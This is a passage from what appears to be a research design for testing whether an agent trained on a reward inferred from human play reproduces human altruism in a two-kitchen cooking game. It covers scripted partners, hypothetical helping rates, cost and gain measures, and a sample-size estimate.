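None of these studies tested whether an agent would give up its own points for a new partner in a new kitchen. An experiment could use the two-kitchen soup game, with a separate score for each chef. Researchers would infer a reward from one group of people and train an agent on it. A second group would then play in the new kitchens with the same partners as the agent. Researchers would judge transfer by comparing the agent's behaviour with this group's, because an agent that gives either more or less than people do has failed to reproduce their concern for others.

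The new kitchens should change how much the helper gives up, for instance by moving the bridge further away. The agent should also meet three scripted partners:

- one that calls for help every time it passes the bridge without an onion;
- one that needs onions just as much but rarely calls;
- one that exploits the helper by calling even when its pot is full.

Comparing how the agent treats a partner who calls often and one who rarely calls shows whether it responds to need or to requests. The reward in Oliveira and colleagues' study has no input for calls, so an agent trained on it should treat both partners alike if their needs and movements are the same. If people give more to the partner who keeps asking, the agent will not match their behaviour.

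Testing with the exploitative partner can distinguish rewards that lead to the same behaviour with other partners or in other situations. In the invented kitchen, a helper who passes an onion loses 2.5 points, and a partner in need gains 5. Moving the bridge raises the helper's loss to 5. The table shows how often four agents would pass an onion when called, assuming the first, second and fourth choose as noisily as people with a precision of 1.

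| Agent | Partner in need | Partner in need, bridge further away | Partner with a full pot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism weight of 0.8 | 82% | 27% | 8% |
| 4 points for each onion the partner receives | 82% | 27% | 82% |
| Clone that passes after 82% of calls | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Selfish | 8% | 1% | 8% |

In the original kitchen, the first three agents are indistinguishable. Moving the bridge identifies the clone, and giving the partner a full pot identifies the agent that values the onion instead of the partner's score.

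Three measurements would describe the result. The first, *help per opportunity*, is the number of onions passed divided by the number the agent picked up while the bridge was free. Dividing by the number of calls would be misleading. If an agent has eight opportunities with each of two partners and passes two onions to each, it helps both at a rate of 25%. But if one partner called ten times and the other twice, the rates per call would be 20% and 100%.

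*Own cost* is how many points the agent loses compared with rounds in which the bridge is closed. *Partner's gain* is how many points the partner gains by the same comparison. Suppose the agent averages 50 points and the partner 30 when the bridge is closed:

| What the agent does with the bridge open | Agent's score | Partner's score | Own cost | Partner's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes onions that the partner needs | 45 | 40 | 5 | 10 |
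| Passes onions that the partner can't use | 45 | 30 | 5 | 0 |
| Passes spare onions while its own pot is full | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |

Only the behaviour in the top row is altruistic. Help per opportunity alone could be the same in all three rows.

To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between helping rates of 27% and 20%, the experiment would need about 570 independent opportunities to help in each group. At ten onions per player, that is 57 players per group. In practice it would need more, because choices made by the same person tend to be similar.

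The agent and the second group of people could also play the donation game, to test the agent on a new task. The researchers should decide how to translate onions into money before they see how people donate. Otherwise, they could choose whichever translation best fits the donations.

Scripted partners ask for help at a fixed rate, but people may learn that an agent gives whenever they ask. A final stage should therefore pair the agent with people over several rounds and pay them for the points they earn themselves. If people's requests and the agent's losses rise from round to round while the people's gains stay flat, the agent is giving up points without helping anyone.
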